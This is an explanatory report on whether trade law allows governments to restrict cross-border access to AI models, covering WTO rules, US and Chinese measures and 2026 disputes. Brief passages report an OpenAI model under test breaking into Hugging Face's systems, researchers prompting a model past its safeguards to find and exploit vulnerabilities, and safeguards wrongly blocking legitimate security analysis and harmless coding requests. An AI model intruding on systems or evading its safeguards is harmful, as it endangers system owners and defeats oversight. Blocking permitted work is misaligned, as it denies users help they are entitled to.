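# Reciprocity and security exceptions in trade law as grounds for restricting access to AI

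## What is the dispute about, and which trade rules does it touch?

An AI access rule is a government measure that controls who may supply or use an artificial intelligence (AI) system across a border. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI models, both have such rules, and trade in AI between them has become lopsided. As of July 2026, China had approved no American model for domestic use, and American AI companies officially refused Chinese customers, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. American businesses, meanwhile, use Chinese models for everyday work. Airbnb reportedly runs a customer-service tool on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the delivery company DoorDash and the coding application Cursor also use Chinese models. Some Americans conclude that the United States should close its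 market too. Others would close it because they regard Chinese AI as a threat to national security.

The dispute intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American ones. US officials floated several countermeasures, including a national emergency declaration and a ban on Chinese models in government systems (Just Security, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*). In reply, 179 AI companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on Chinese models that anyone can download. Washington had imposed no general ban by mid-October (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). However, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies in July to remove the products of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, from their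 systems, and published the order in October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). China's commerce ministry nonetheless accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

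### Inward and outward rules, and the grounds for them

Inward rules limit foreign AI at home. Examples are the DeepSeek order and China's requirement that every developer, foreign or domestic, submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. Outward rules limit what foreigners may do with domestic AI. MacCarthy describes American export controls as a de facto licensing regime, under which officials decide whether the general public, approved users or nobody may have a new model. A bar on foreign nationals would also have effects at home, shutting many engineers out of their own employers' models. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories as high as 70 percent. Hsu, of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites reports that Chinese authorities have discussed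 limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai.

An American company's refusal to serve Chinese customers is not an AI access rule, because the decision is the company's and not a government's. This complicates the complaint that China has closed its market. American chatbots are unavailable in China partly because of Beijing's approval process and partly because of the American companies' terms of use, so a change in Chinese law alone would not make them available. Chinese researchers and company experts still reach American models through overseas proxies. MacCarthy reports that the authorities tolerated this until they began telling users to uninstall the models of one American company, Anthropic.

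Governments defend restrictions on foreign AI entering their markets on two main grounds. A restriction based on reciprocity responds to another country's limits. It keeps that country's suppliers out until the country admits the restricting country's suppliers, regardless of how good or dangerous their products are. A security restriction responds to a danger, such as espionage, sabotage or help with weapons, and should end when the danger does, regardless of how open the other market is. Politicians mix the two. According to Just Security's analysis, a policy that treats Chinese downloadable models as too risky but spares American ones uses safety as a smokescreen for protectionism. A practical way to tell the grounds apart is to ask what would end the restriction. If a Chinese decision to admit American chatbots would end it, the restriction rests on reciprocity, regardless of the reasons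 given in the order's preamble.

Some American complaints fit neither the reciprocity ground nor the security ground. Officials accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in this case one of Anthropic's. Moonshot denies it. The accusation concerns intellectual property, and the US International Trade Commission can already exclude infringing imports.

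### Hosted services and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, so the supplier handles every request and can cut off any account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, which are the numerical parameters it acquires in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then download them, alter them and run the model without further contact with the developer. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July, eleven days after the model's release.

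The same model can be available both as a hosted service and as a download. An American firm might use Kimi K3 on Moonshot's servers, run it on servers rented from an American cloud company, or run it on its own machines. A Chinese company sells the firm a service and receives its data only in the first case. A ban on Chinese AI services would therefore miss much of the Chinese AI that Americans use. A ban on models of Chinese origin would cover all of it on paper, but the government would have to police copies held by its own citizens and would have no foreign account to block.

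MacCarthy would address that difficulty by regulating distributors. Cloud companies and the websites GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software and models, would have to make sure that foreign open models had passed American safety tests before hosting them. Hugging Face has itself relied on a foreign open model. After an OpenAI model under test broke into its systems, Hugging Face asked an American hosted model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards wrongly flagged the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Z.ai supplied no service in that episode, so it is unclear for the purposes of trade law what, if anything, crossed the border, and when.

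### The duties in the trade agreements

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the agreements that set most of the world's common trade rules. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947, covers goods, such as a server full of AI chips. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since January 1995, covers services, such as a chatbot subscription. Neither mentions AI. Chander argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* that GATS still applies, because it governs measures affecting trade in services, whatever technology delivers them. GATS covers state as well as federal measures, so a single American state's ban on Chinese chatbots would count.

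Most-favoured-nation treatment (MFN) is the duty to treat every WTO member's goods or services at least as well as like ones from any other country. If the United States lets a French company's chatbot serve American customers, MFN forbids it to shut out a like chatbot because the supplier is Chinese. The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS, 1995) requires members to give this treatment "immediately and unconditionally". METI, Japan's trade ministry, explains that governments wrote an unconditional clause into GATT after the Second World War because many blamed prewar trade blocs for helping to cause the war. Countries could list exemptions from the GATS clause when they joined. These were limited in principle to ten years, but about 90 members still had some in 2013.

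National treatment is the duty to treat foreign goods or services no worse than like domestic ones. It applies to all goods, as does MFN, and the WTO (1996) describes the two as the components of non-discrimination. A special sales tax on imported AI servers would breach it. For services, it binds a country only in the sectors that the country has chosen to list. *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013), the WTO's introduction, explains that a country that must treat imported goods like its own can still charge a tariff at the border, but most services cannot be charged at the border, so universal national treatment for them would come close to free trade. A rule worded identically for domestic and foreign companies can still breach the duty if it puts the foreign ones at a competitive disadvantage. For example, an order that every chatbot company keep its servers inside the country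 could be a breach, because domestic companies would already have theirs there.

Market access commitments are promises not to use six kinds of restriction, mainly caps on the number of suppliers or the volume of business, and limits on foreign ownership. A law that licensed only three chatbot companies would be a cap on suppliers even if it treated domestic and foreign applicants alike.

A country records these promises in its schedule of commitments. GATS recognises four modes of supplying a service, and the schedule has separate entries on market access and national treatment for each mode, so each listed sector has at least eight entries.

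| Mode of supply | What crosses the border | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-border supply | The service | A lawyer in Brazil queries a model on servers in Oregon |
| 2. Consumption abroad | The customer | A Brazilian student in Boston subscribes to a local AI tutor |
| 3. Commercial presence | The company | A Chinese AI developer opens a subsidiary in São Paulo |
| 4. Presence of natural persons | The worker | An engineer flies to São Paulo to adapt a model for a bank |

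In a country's schedule, "none" means that the country keeps no limitations and has promised full openness, while "unbound" means that it has promised nothing. A country with "none" under mode 1 in a sector that includes AI services has therefore committed to letting its residents query foreign models. A country with "unbound" there may stop them from doing so without breaking a commitment, but it must still respect MFN, which applies to listed and unlisted sectors alike. Some members have listed fewer than five sectors and others several dozen. A country may withdraw a commitment after three years if it compensates the members harmed by the change.

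### Two meanings of reciprocity

Both sides of the AI argument can appeal to reciprocity because the word has two meanings in trade law. The older meaning is bargaining. Country A opens its market for data processing, country B opens its banking market in return, and MFN then extends both concessions to every other member without requiring concessions from them. The concessions need not match sector for sector. The GATS preamble describes this as negotiations "on a mutually advantageous basis" that secure an overall balance of rights and obligations.

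Reciprocity can also mean withholding access. Country A keeps out country B's chatbots until B lets in A's, while still admitting chatbots from other countries. Unlike bargaining reciprocity, which opens markets to everyone, this opens or closes them country by country, a practice that unconditional MFN was meant to end.

American trade policy has moved towards the second meaning. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative, USTR (2025), told WTO members that MFN was "unsuitable for this era" and that countries must be able to treat different partners differently. USTR's later paper, *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), called reciprocity a bedrock founding principle of the WTO and proposed discussing its link with MFN. In the same month the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, described a trading system in transition to "reciprocity and balance" (USTR, 2026). Reciprocal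 bargaining was a founding principle, but this gives little support to withholding access, because the founders joined their bargains to a duty not to discriminate. A letter to Greer posted by the Senate Finance Committee (2025) also objects that Congress has written the MFN principle into American law and that a communication to the WTO, sent without consulting Congress, does not alter the US position.

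Demands for reciprocal treatment predate the AI dispute. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, had already discussed a thought experiment by the analyst John Lash, who wondered whether Americans would accept it if China subjected their investments to the same security reviews that the United States imposes on Chinese investors. The same question applies to AI, where a government that demands equal access has to be ready for the other side to copy its restrictions.

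### Exceptions, courts and the order of analysis

Two sets of clauses excuse measures that would otherwise breach these duties. The general exceptions (GATT Article XX, GATS Article XIV) cover measures necessary for aims such as public order, health or privacy, provided that the country does not apply them as arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection. A ban on every chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, whatever its nationality, could plausibly qualify. The security exceptions (GATT Article XXI, GATS Article XIV bis) cover action that a country "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain listed situations, including war "or other emergency in international relations". A country at war that blocked its enemy's chatbots would have a strong case. Some governments say that "considers" makes the exception self-judging, meaning that only the country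 invoking it may assess its use. *National security and intellectual property protection of critical technologies* (Li and Kasap, 2025) describes how WTO panels have claimed a power of review since 2019.

Only governments can bring WTO complaints, so Moonshot could not challenge an American ban there, though China could. A panel hears the case first. The loser may appeal to the Appellate Body, a court of seven members, three of whom sit on each case. It has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because its members' terms ran out and nobody replaced them, as METI's *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body* explains. On 24 February 2026 the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to fill the seats, and it also appealed to the empty court against a ruling on its own tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body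 that it keeps non-functional*. Lawyers call this an appeal "into the void" because the ruling never becomes binding. Some WTO members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration instead, an arrangement that Pahis (2024) examines in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*.

Trade lawyers assess a restriction by asking, in this order, whether the agreements cover it, whether it breaches a duty, whether an exception excuses it, and whether anyone can enforce the conclusion.

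Arcadia, the imaginary country that the WTO uses to explain schedules of commitments, has listed only retailing in its schedule. If it forbids its residents to use chatbots from Ruritania because Ruritania admits none of Arcadia's, GATS covers the ban, since a government has restricted the use of a service. If Arcadia had only stopped its own ministries from buying Ruritanian chatbots, GATS Article XIII would have settled most of the dispute, because it exempts government purchasing from the rules on MFN, national treatment and market access. The same clause probably covers the American order on DeepSeek.

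Arcadia has made no commitment on AI services, so Ruritania cannot rely on national treatment or market access, but it can invoke the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule because chatbots from other countries remain available in Arcadia. The general and security exceptions do not list another country's closed market as a justification. Arcadia would therefore have to plead another ground, most likely security, and show that its facts fit one of the listed situations.

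Ruritania might then win before a panel and still get no remedy if Arcadia appeals, because the vacancies on the Appellate Body prevent it from hearing the case. Arcadia had a lawful way to pursue its original grievance. If Ruritania's closure broke one of Ruritania's own commitments, Arcadia could have complained to the WTO. If Ruritania then ignored a final ruling in Arcadia's favour, Arcadia could have asked for permission to suspend obligations in return. The vacancies obstruct that route just as badly.

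## Who is shut out of whose AI market, and under which national laws?

Real restrictions are less straightforward than Arcadia's imaginary ban. China's main barrier to American chatbots is a filing system that also applies to Chinese companies. For eighteen days in June 2026, the United States used a law written for exports to bar foreigners from using two American models.

### China's filing system

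In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. The measures built on two earlier sets of rules, on recommendation algorithms (2021) and synthetic media (2022). The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called these two and the draft of the 2023 measures China's most concrete regulations on algorithms and AI.

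The 2023 measures adopted the filing method of the 2021 rules. A company whose chatbot could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm with the CAC and carry out a security assessment. In practice, it applies through the CAC's provincial office, submits information about its training data and blocked keywords, and reports how the model answered a bank of test questions. A technical standard of February 2024 set minimums of 2,000 such questions and a 95 percent refusal rate on a separate set that the model should not answer. It also required companies building a public service on someone else's model to use one already filed with the CAC. Unfiled American models were therefore closed to Chinese app makers as well as to the Chinese public.

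The filing procedure does not depend on the applicant's nationality. The CAC reported that it had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, but according to MacCarthy it had approved no American model by July 2026. An American company that applied would have to make its chatbot uphold the "core socialist values" that the measures demand, for example by refusing or deflecting questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. If a foreign service reaches Chinese users without complying, the CAC can have network operators block it.

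The measures exempt companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public. This may be one reason the authorities long tolerated Chinese researchers' use of American models, although connecting through an unapproved proxy can breach separate Chinese rules on foreign internet traffic.

The 2026 instruction to uninstall Anthropic's models is a different kind of rule because it names a supplier. According to MacCarthy, officials cited security flaws that would let the United States watch what users do. MacCarthy cites no statute for the instruction, and China has no general AI law to base it on. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft, according to *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a survey by the legal directory Legal 500.

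### The American companies' own refusal

On 9 July 2024, OpenAI began blocking access to its application programming interface (API), the channel through which other companies' software queries a model, from countries it did not support, including China. It had announced the block in June. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred any company more than half owned by owners from unsupported countries, wherever the company operates. Under that policy, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company cannot buy access to Anthropic's model, Claude.

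No American statute required either decision at the time. Anthropic cited the risk that Chinese authorities could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A chip rule that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 also takes a subsidiary's parent into account, but the test is where the parent has its headquarters, not who owns more than half of the company.

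### China's draft export controls

In July 2026 the news site Semafor relayed a Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, including open-source ones. Semafor noted that limits could damage Beijing's claim that its open models are a development tool for poorer countries. Trivium China, a policy research firm, thought the commerce ministry's reported talks with Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and other developers could change how Chinese companies release model weights.

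On 16 October the commerce ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine, to the Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. Companies need a licence to export restricted technologies, as China Daily's *New catalogue of technologies prohibited and restricted from export published* (2025) explained when the ministry last revised the list. The proposed prohibitions include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents serving defence, core government affairs or critical information infrastructure.

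The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If Alibaba built a version of Qwen with a restricted technique, a Brazilian bank could query it on Alibaba's servers without a Chinese licence, but Alibaba would need one to install it on the bank's machines in São Paulo. Technology that companies have already made public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, so Kimi K3's published weights should remain available. Future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure.

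The draft already has some legal effect, since companies have had to register some transfers in advance from the day it was published, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The ministry presents the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). A precedent gives reason to doubt that it is only routine. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the ministries added recommendation algorithms to the same catalogue, which gave Beijing a veto over the sale. The timing in 2026 is harder to interpret, because the draft came out while China and the United States were making progress on a mechanism to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to PBS News' *China says it will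 curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government made its broadest use of an outward rule against Anthropic. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release. The order said it did not create mandatory licensing. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

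Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users, including Americans.

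Lutnick's stated fear was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter, carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the tests on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company already offered them.

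The order also affected far more people than it was meant to stop. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that they had to worry about any internal tool that passed a foreign employee's request to either model. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them. The European Union won an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House.

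On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked whether openly available models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to end the restriction.

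On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that builds software for lawyers, sued the US government, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control and emergency powers acts. The company depended on Fable 5, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

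Lutnick loosened the restriction on 26 June with a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to American organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, because the government trusted its users. Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public. On the same day OpenAI limited a new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, without a licence order.

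On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. It had promised to look for security risks, agree protocols for future releases with the government, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane complained that there were no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal. According to HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, Anthropic meanwhile changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information it could obey a similar order in future without cutting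 off its American customers.

### The legal grounds for the June order

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, tell a company by letter that it needs a licence. BIS may do this when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

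Both provisions fit awkwardly. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, and Lutnick did not identify what Fable 5 was necessary for. BIS had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely on someone else's server is not an export, provided that no code or technology is transferred. Fable 5's users only sent it requests. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks that power, which is a fair inference but not a conclusive one, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt.

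The order's weakest point was probably its breadth, because a rule about military intelligence services in listed countries hardly justifies a ban on Canadian software developers. The four members of Congress also asked whether the department had skipped the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Mayer Brown acknowledged that the risk from foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities.

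No court ruled on any of this. Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to its lawyers' firm in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order remains available as an untested precedent. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, classes the order as "certainly harmful".

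### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The next outward rule concerned the chips that models run on. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop this and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The rule took effect on 19 November.

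Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to move them within a country, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Separate sites count together if their operator links them to share work.

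The rule is more careful than the June letter about remote access. It attaches a condition about later use to the sale or movement of the chip itself, which BIS can plainly control, and does not treat renting a chip as an export. A data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips lawfully may therefore need a licence if it begins to serve a large Chinese customer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the department's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable.

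The same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for customers that have American parent companies. It also deletes the only export classification written specifically for AI model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. If the Commerce Department wants to keep foreigners from accessing an American model, it will probably send the company a letter again, which will raise the same doubts about remote access.

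### American restrictions on Chinese models

US restrictions on foreign AI began with government devices. Texas barred DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The Defense Department and other federal agencies also ban Chinese models in their systems, according to MacCarthy, and the July 2026 order on DeepSeek extended such a ban across the civilian agencies. Some state attorneys general want Congress to pass a ban covering all government devices, as it did for TikTok. These rules need little legal authority, since a government may generally choose its own software.

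Rules for private companies have been harder to adopt. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published after the release of Kimi K3, reported that parts of the administration proposed several measures in 2025. One would have put Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled items without a licence. A proposed executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. The Commerce Department circulated draft rules under its powers over technology supply chains, and intelligence and cyber officials considered a public warning about Chinese laboratories. Others in the administration who wanted to keep regulation light stopped all four.

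By July 2026 several of those opponents had left, and the success of Kimi K3 revived the proposals. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy cites, had named a national emergency order as another possible route. Zhou reported that none of this had produced a general ban by mid-October, and the November rule on chips does not restrict Americans' use of Chinese models. The Entity List proposal had gone furthest. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but the administration held off for fear of angering Beijing.

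Officials may be able to discourage the use of Chinese models without a ban. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the real method was "slower and more durable" and consisted of procurement rules, threats of listing, and public pressure on American companies that use the models. A company that drops Qwen for these reasons has no order to challenge in court, and China would have trouble identifying a measure to complain about.

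Other countries have restricted AI services on different grounds. Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, as it had temporarily done to ChatGPT in 2023. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek in February 2025 for a similar reason and allowed them again in April. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 on security grounds. The Italian and Korean restrictions ended, or could end, when the company changed its conduct, even if China did not change its policy towards Italian or Korean AI.

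### What the statutes can reach

A government that wants to restrict foreign AI needs a statute that covers both its reason and what it wants to block. The main laws differ in the reasons and targets they cover.

| Law | What the government must establish | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 | A foreign practice breaks a trade agreement, or is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens US commerce | Impose duties on goods, or fees and restrictions on services |
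| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 | An unusual and extraordinary foreign threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy | Block or prohibit transactions with foreigners |
| US technology supply-chain rules | An undue or unacceptable security risk from technology linked to a foreign adversary | Prohibit transactions or attach conditions |
| US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A national security or foreign policy reason | Require licences for exports |
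| EU International Procurement Instrument of 2022 | Serious and recurrent barriers to EU bidders in another country's public contracts | Mark down or exclude that country's bids |
| EU Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 | Economic pressure intended to change a decision by the EU or a member state | Restrict goods, services, investment or procurement |
| China's Foreign Trade Law | Discriminatory restrictions on trade with China | Take corresponding measures |

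Section 301 is the American law closest to a reciprocity ground. The practices it treats as "unreasonable" include denying fair and equitable market opportunities, and the US Trade Representative must take into account the "reciprocal opportunities" that foreign firms have in the United States when judging them. An American complaint about China's filing system is therefore stronger while Chinese models remain freely available to Americans.

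The procedure may take a year, because the Trade Representative must investigate, consult the other government and hear the public. Restrictions on services would also not cover downloaded models such as Kimi K3. However, the response need not involve AI, so a finding against China's treatment of American chatbots could lead to tariffs on Chinese cars.

IEEPA is faster, since it requires only that the president declare an emergency, and the threat need not be military. In April 2025 President Trump declared an emergency over trade deficits and a lack of reciprocity in trade, and used it to impose what he called reciprocal tariffs. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the act does not authorise tariffs. It did not decide whether a lack of reciprocity can count as an emergency. The act still allows the president to prohibit transactions outright,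 so Chinese AI companies could still face a ban under it.

A better defence is IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. It bars the president from using the act to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials in any format, such as films, publications and news feeds. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied on the exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Congress later passed a separate law to force TikTok's sale.

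Chatbot answers look much like the text and images that the exemption protects. Model weights are a harder case. A company fighting a ban would point out that developers publish weights openly, like a paper or a data set. The government would answer that weights are a tool, which nobody reads for information, and that a ban on running a model does not regulate the import of information. The government's argument seems stronger for a ban on using models in power stations than for a ban on downloading them.

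The supply-chain rules rest on an executive order that President Trump issued under IEEPA in May 2019. They let the Commerce Department prohibit the purchase, installation or use of information technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, a category that includes China. The department used them in June 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Because the rules cover use, they could in theory stop an American cloud company from running Kimi K3, even though Moonshot sells it no service. IEEPA's limits also apply to the rules, so a company could invoke the exemption for informational materials against them too. The department must find a security risk, and China's refusal to approve American models would not qualify as one.

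Export control law works in the other direction. The Entity List formally restricts what Americans send to a listed company but does not forbid them to download what that company publishes, although Axios described a listing of Chinese laboratories as effectively cutting off American access. BIS put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, and Hugging Face could still use the company's GLM 5.2 after the break-in at its own systems in 2026. A listing would hurt a Chinese laboratory mainly by depriving it of American chips and software and by frightening customers.

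The European Union has separated the grounds more clearly. Its International Procurement Instrument rests on reciprocity alone. If Chinese ministries refused to buy from Mistral, a French AI developer, the European Commission could investigate, negotiate and then exclude Chinese chatbots from public contracts worth 5 million euros or more. Private buyers would be unaffected. The Commission first used the instrument in June 2025, against Chinese medical devices. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, which requires neither a closed market nor a security threat, would apply if, for example, Washington threatened to cut Europeans off from American models unless the EU repealed a digital law. It would not have applied to the June 2026 order, because Lutnick asked nothing of the EU.

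China's Foreign Trade Law, revised effective March 2026, has the simplest reciprocity clause. If another country adopts discriminatory prohibitions or restrictions on trade with China, Beijing may take corresponding measures against it. The clause requires no security finding and no investigation comparable to Section 301. The law also allows restrictions for national security, the ground for the controls in the technology catalogue. An American ban on models of Chinese origin would give Beijing an obvious reason to invoke the reciprocity clause. But Beijing has approved no American model, so it would have little American AI left to shut out and would probably retaliate against other goods or services.

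## May a country close its market because another has closed its own?

American and Chinese statutes let a government respond to a closed market by closing its own, but WTO law generally does not. If GATS covers AI services at all, the United States owes Chinese suppliers most-favored-nation treatment however China treats American chatbots. China's failure to approve American models therefore gives the United States something to bargain over, and perhaps grounds for a legal complaint, but no right under WTO law to single out Chinese suppliers.

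### Conditional and unconditional MFN

Unlike today's MFN rule, the first American MFN clause, in a 1778 treaty with France, was conditional. If the United States gave a third country a trade privilege in return for a concession, France got the privilege only by making the same concession. USTR recounts this history in its March 2026 paper and quotes John Jay, who ran American foreign affairs in 1787. Jay thought it unjust that the Dutch should receive "without any price at all" a privilege that France had obtained in return for a concession.

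A conditional clause would suit advocates of reciprocity in AI because the United States could admit the French developer Mistral, since France admits American chatbots, and refuse Moonshot until China admits them too. An unconditional clause forbids treating the two developers differently on that basis.

The United States switched to unconditional MFN in 1923. Conditional clauses had been difficult to apply because every concession to one country led to disputes with all the others about what would count as an equivalent concession in return. American exporters were also selling more manufactured goods abroad by then and stood to gain from automatic equal treatment in foreign markets. The United States later pressed for an unconditional clause in GATT, and the drafters of GATS copied the wording.

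### The Belgian family allowances case

The direct precedent on reciprocity dates from 1952. Belgium required employers to pay for family allowances, and it charged a 7.5 percent levy on its public bodies' purchases of goods from countries that did not. The royal order described the levy as compensation for the scheme's cost to Belgian producers. Belgium exempted goods from Luxembourg, the Netherlands, France, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Denmark and Norway complained, and Norway added that its own employers bore burdens as heavy as Belgian employers did (GATT records of the complaint).

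According to GATT's *Report on Belgian Family Allowances* (1952), because Belgium had exempted some countries' goods, it had to exempt like goods from every member, and those members' family allowance systems were "irrelevant". A law that admitted chatbots only from countries that approve American ones would likewise make a foreign supplier's treatment depend on its government's policy.

The panel thought it would be difficult for members to reach "a very definite ruling", but it recommended that Belgium remove the discrimination. Much of its legal discussion concerned GATT's provisional application at the time, which allowed countries to keep some older laws. Belgium's law dated from 1930. Provisional application ended when the WTO began in 1995, so a government could not rely on it now.

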